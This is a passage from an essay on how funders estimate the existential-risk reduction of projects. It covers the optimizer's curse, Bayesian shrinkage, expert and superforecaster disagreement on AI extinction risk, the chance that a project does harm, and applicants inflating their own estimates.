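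Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, described Bayesian adjustment as "straightforward". Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by a former GiveWell analyst, disputes this. The analyst thinks the method may be excellent for organisations with plenty of data on both their predictions and the measured results, but funders facing novel problems have no such data. In the analyst's view, inventing a prior to fill the gap makes a guess look like a general method. The analyst recommends trying several models instead and favouring projects that look good under most of them.

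Funders can get part of the missing information from their own assessors. If two people independently estimate the same 100 projects, the correlation between the logarithms of their estimates shows how much of the variation comes from the projects rather than from error. In the example it would be 0.2, the weight that the formula requires. A funder could run this test in a few weeks, without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. The test works only if the assessors are independent, since a shared briefing would make their estimates look more reliable than they are. Funders could learn a lot from it, because Sempere's researchers disagreed by many orders of magnitude about how much research varies in value.

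According to titotal, GiveWell doesn't adjust explicitly for the optimizer's curse, partly because of these difficulties. It scrutinizes its leading options closely and discounts some uncertain results individually. For example, it multiplies the effect found in the main evidence for deworming by 0.13. titotal found no discussion of the curse in connection with Rethink Priorities' model for comparing causes, whose estimates are far more speculative than GiveWell's.

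### Disagreement about the baseline

More opinions have been published on the baseline risk than on any other input. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. According to the Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Their forecasts for catastrophes in general were proportionally closer, at 20% and 9%. Few participants changed their views.

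Estimates also differ between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, so a minority must have given very high figures. The median audience member chose the range from 40% to 60%. However, people who attend an event about existential risk are more likely to worry about it, and the audience's question was worded slightly differently.

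One person's answer can depend heavily on a single assumption. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's most recent survey, conducted in May and June 2026, which asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. These figures are not comparable with the 3% from 2022, because a disaster could kill 10% of people without threatening humanity's survival.

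One way to decide whose estimates to trust might be to check who has predicted recent events best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes such a check on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred on four tests of AI, and experts had given it 24.6%. One of these tests was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance.

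That seems to favour the more worried group, but both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, and their accuracy across all 38 questions was nearly identical. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Earlier, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts had tended to give lower risks. This was slight evidence for the optimists, but predicting opinions is different from predicting events. So far, the checks don't show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better baseline.

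A funder choosing between two AI projects doesn't need to know the baseline AI risk, because it cancels out of the comparison. For example, the invented test for hidden goals removes 0.09% of AI risk, and a fellowship that also costs $1 million removes 0.03%, so the test removes three times as much at any baseline. The funder does need the baseline to compare the test with a $1 million project on pathogens, which removes 0.1 basis points of risk regardless of the AI risk.

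| Baseline AI risk | Test for hidden goals | Fellowship | Pathogen project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.034 bp | 0.011 bp | 0.1 bp |
| 3% | 0.27 bp | 0.09 bp | 0.1 bp |
| 25% | 2.25 bp | 0.75 bp | 0.1 bp |

The test is three times as valuable as the fellowship in every row. An error in the baseline also can't create an optimizer's curse among AI projects, because it raises or lowers all their estimates together. But the pathogen project is the best of the three at a baseline of 0.38% and the worst at 25%, so a funder comparing AI with other dangers has to take a position on the baseline.

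The baseline doesn't cancel if it is related to the other factors. Someone who expects a high risk because AI will advance quickly should also expect less time for research. If the fellowship's new researchers need eight years to produce anything, while the test would be ready in two, rapid progress raises the baseline but makes the fellowship nearly worthless. Two forecasters with different baselines could then also disagree about the ratio.

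### A small chance of harm

Unlike the adjustments so far, which change only an estimate's size, the possibility of harm can turn an estimate from positive to negative. A small chance of harm is enough because the expected benefits are so small.

In the first calculation for the invented test, a 1% chance of raising the risk by one percentage point outweighs the expected benefit of 0.9 basis points. If the rise were 0.3 percentage points, a 1% chance of it would cause an expected harm of a third of the benefit, but a 4% chance would make the project harmful on balance. Nobody has the data to tell whether such a chance is 1% or 4%.

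The error calculation raises the same worry. Suppose the true benefit and the true harm could each differ from the estimate by a factor of 12 at one standard deviation, independently. If the best guess for the harm is a third of the benefit, there is about a 38% chance that the harm is actually larger than the benefit. If the best guess is a tenth of the benefit, the chance is still about 25%. A funder who cares only about the average effect should fund the project in both cases, since that average is positive. But it would be sensible to spend some money first on studying the harm, or to ask the team to share the test privately with developers' safety staff.

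Shrinking an estimate towards zero never changes its sign, but zero may be the wrong prior. Michael Dickens, one of Hazem's critics, believed that much past safety research had done harm. Suppose a funder agrees and expects a typical project of this cost to add 0.5 basis points of risk. If the funder gives a weight of 0.2 to the team's estimate of a 0.9 basis point reduction, the adjusted figure is 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5, or −0.22 basis points, which means the project is expected to increase risk. The team could respond more persuasively by showing why its project differs from the ones that did harm than by raising its estimate of the benefit.

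Estimators commonly use lognormal distributions, which hide this problem because they exclude negative values. Ord made a similar point about global health. He considered a lognormal curve a useful approximation, but inaccurate at the low end because some programmes make people worse off.

### Estimates written by applicants

Applicants usually know more about their project than the funder does, which is a reason to let them estimate how much it reduces existential risk, but they also have the strongest incentive to inflate the estimate.

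A team can raise its estimate severalfold without giving any figure that a reviewer could easily call absurd. If the invented team raised each of its five guesses by half, it would claim a 15% baseline risk, a 30% share addressed, a 7.5% chance of success and 45% for both adoption and the counterfactual share. The estimate would rise from 0.9 to 6.8 basis points, because the guesses are multiplied together and 1.5⁵ is about 7.6.

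Choosing projects by their estimates then rewards exaggeration. If half the applicants in the earlier example of 100 projects inflate their estimates by this factor of 7.6, and their projects are no better than the others, the project with the highest estimate will come from an inflating applicant nearly nine times in ten. Honest applicants who notice this will feel pressure to inflate their estimates too.

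The funder could divide every estimate by 7.6 to compensate, but that would penalize applicants who gave honest estimates. The hypothetical project's cost would rise from $1.1 million to $8.4 million per basis point and fail the $7.4 million benchmark. A better precaution is to stop applicants from choosing the inputs that don't depend on their project. The funder can set one baseline for all AI applicants and ask the companies, rather than the team, about adoption.

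Karnofsky also worried that if donors simply choose the highest estimate, charities do best by saying they work on the most promising kind of programme and disclosing nothing about how well they run it. Shrinkage reduces this problem by giving more weight to well-supported estimates, so applicants have a reason to provide evidence. The invented team might publish a pilot result that lowers its estimated chance of success from 5% to 4% and still gain, if the funder trusts the new figure more. But the funder has to judge the quality of the evidence, because applicants can overstate their certainty as easily as their impact.

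### Whether explicit numbers expose disagreements

People who make these estimates often defend them by arguing that an explicit number, even a bad one, lets others see exactly where they disagree. Several mistakes in published estimates support this. A member of Samotsvety could correct Hazem's 0.75% within weeks because Hazem had attributed a particular number to a particular group. A reader of the code for the Center for AI Safety's models traced nearly all of a social event's estimated benefit to one assumption about how attendees would change their research. ALLFED's representative noticed that an evaluator had used opposite reasoning for two halves of the same estimate.

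Giving a number makes a mistake possible to find, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it. NunoSempere's price for Rethink Priorities' AI megaproject and Sempere's direct estimate for GovAI both appeared with errors that simple arithmetic would have revealed. Smith and Winkler's wrong figures passed an academic journal's review before a consultant noticed them. Readers checked Hazem's estimate closely because they cared about the answer, but most grant applications have far fewer readers.

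People can also repeat a number without the doubts that came with it. A reader who doesn't know how much SoGive's standard for charities draws on Linch Zhang's rough range may mistake several people's reactions to one guess for a consensus.

Karnofsky doubted that, when the inputs are very rough, a formula's transparency makes up for leaving out much of what an experienced person knows. He preferred to present his intuition as an intuition and test it in discussion. But critics have little to examine if a funder says only that a project feels weak, or if a rater, like one of Sempere's, gives a single grant 71% of the value of nine without showing why. The rater could have written down the two or three beliefs behind the intuition, which takes less work than a full calculation and is much easier to question than the intuition alone.

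Identifying where people disagree doesn't settle the disagreement. The participants in the 2022 tournament wrote down their probabilities, explained them and argued for months, and the experts still put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The critic's dispute over the invented project's adoption figure is easier to settle, because the team can ask the companies.
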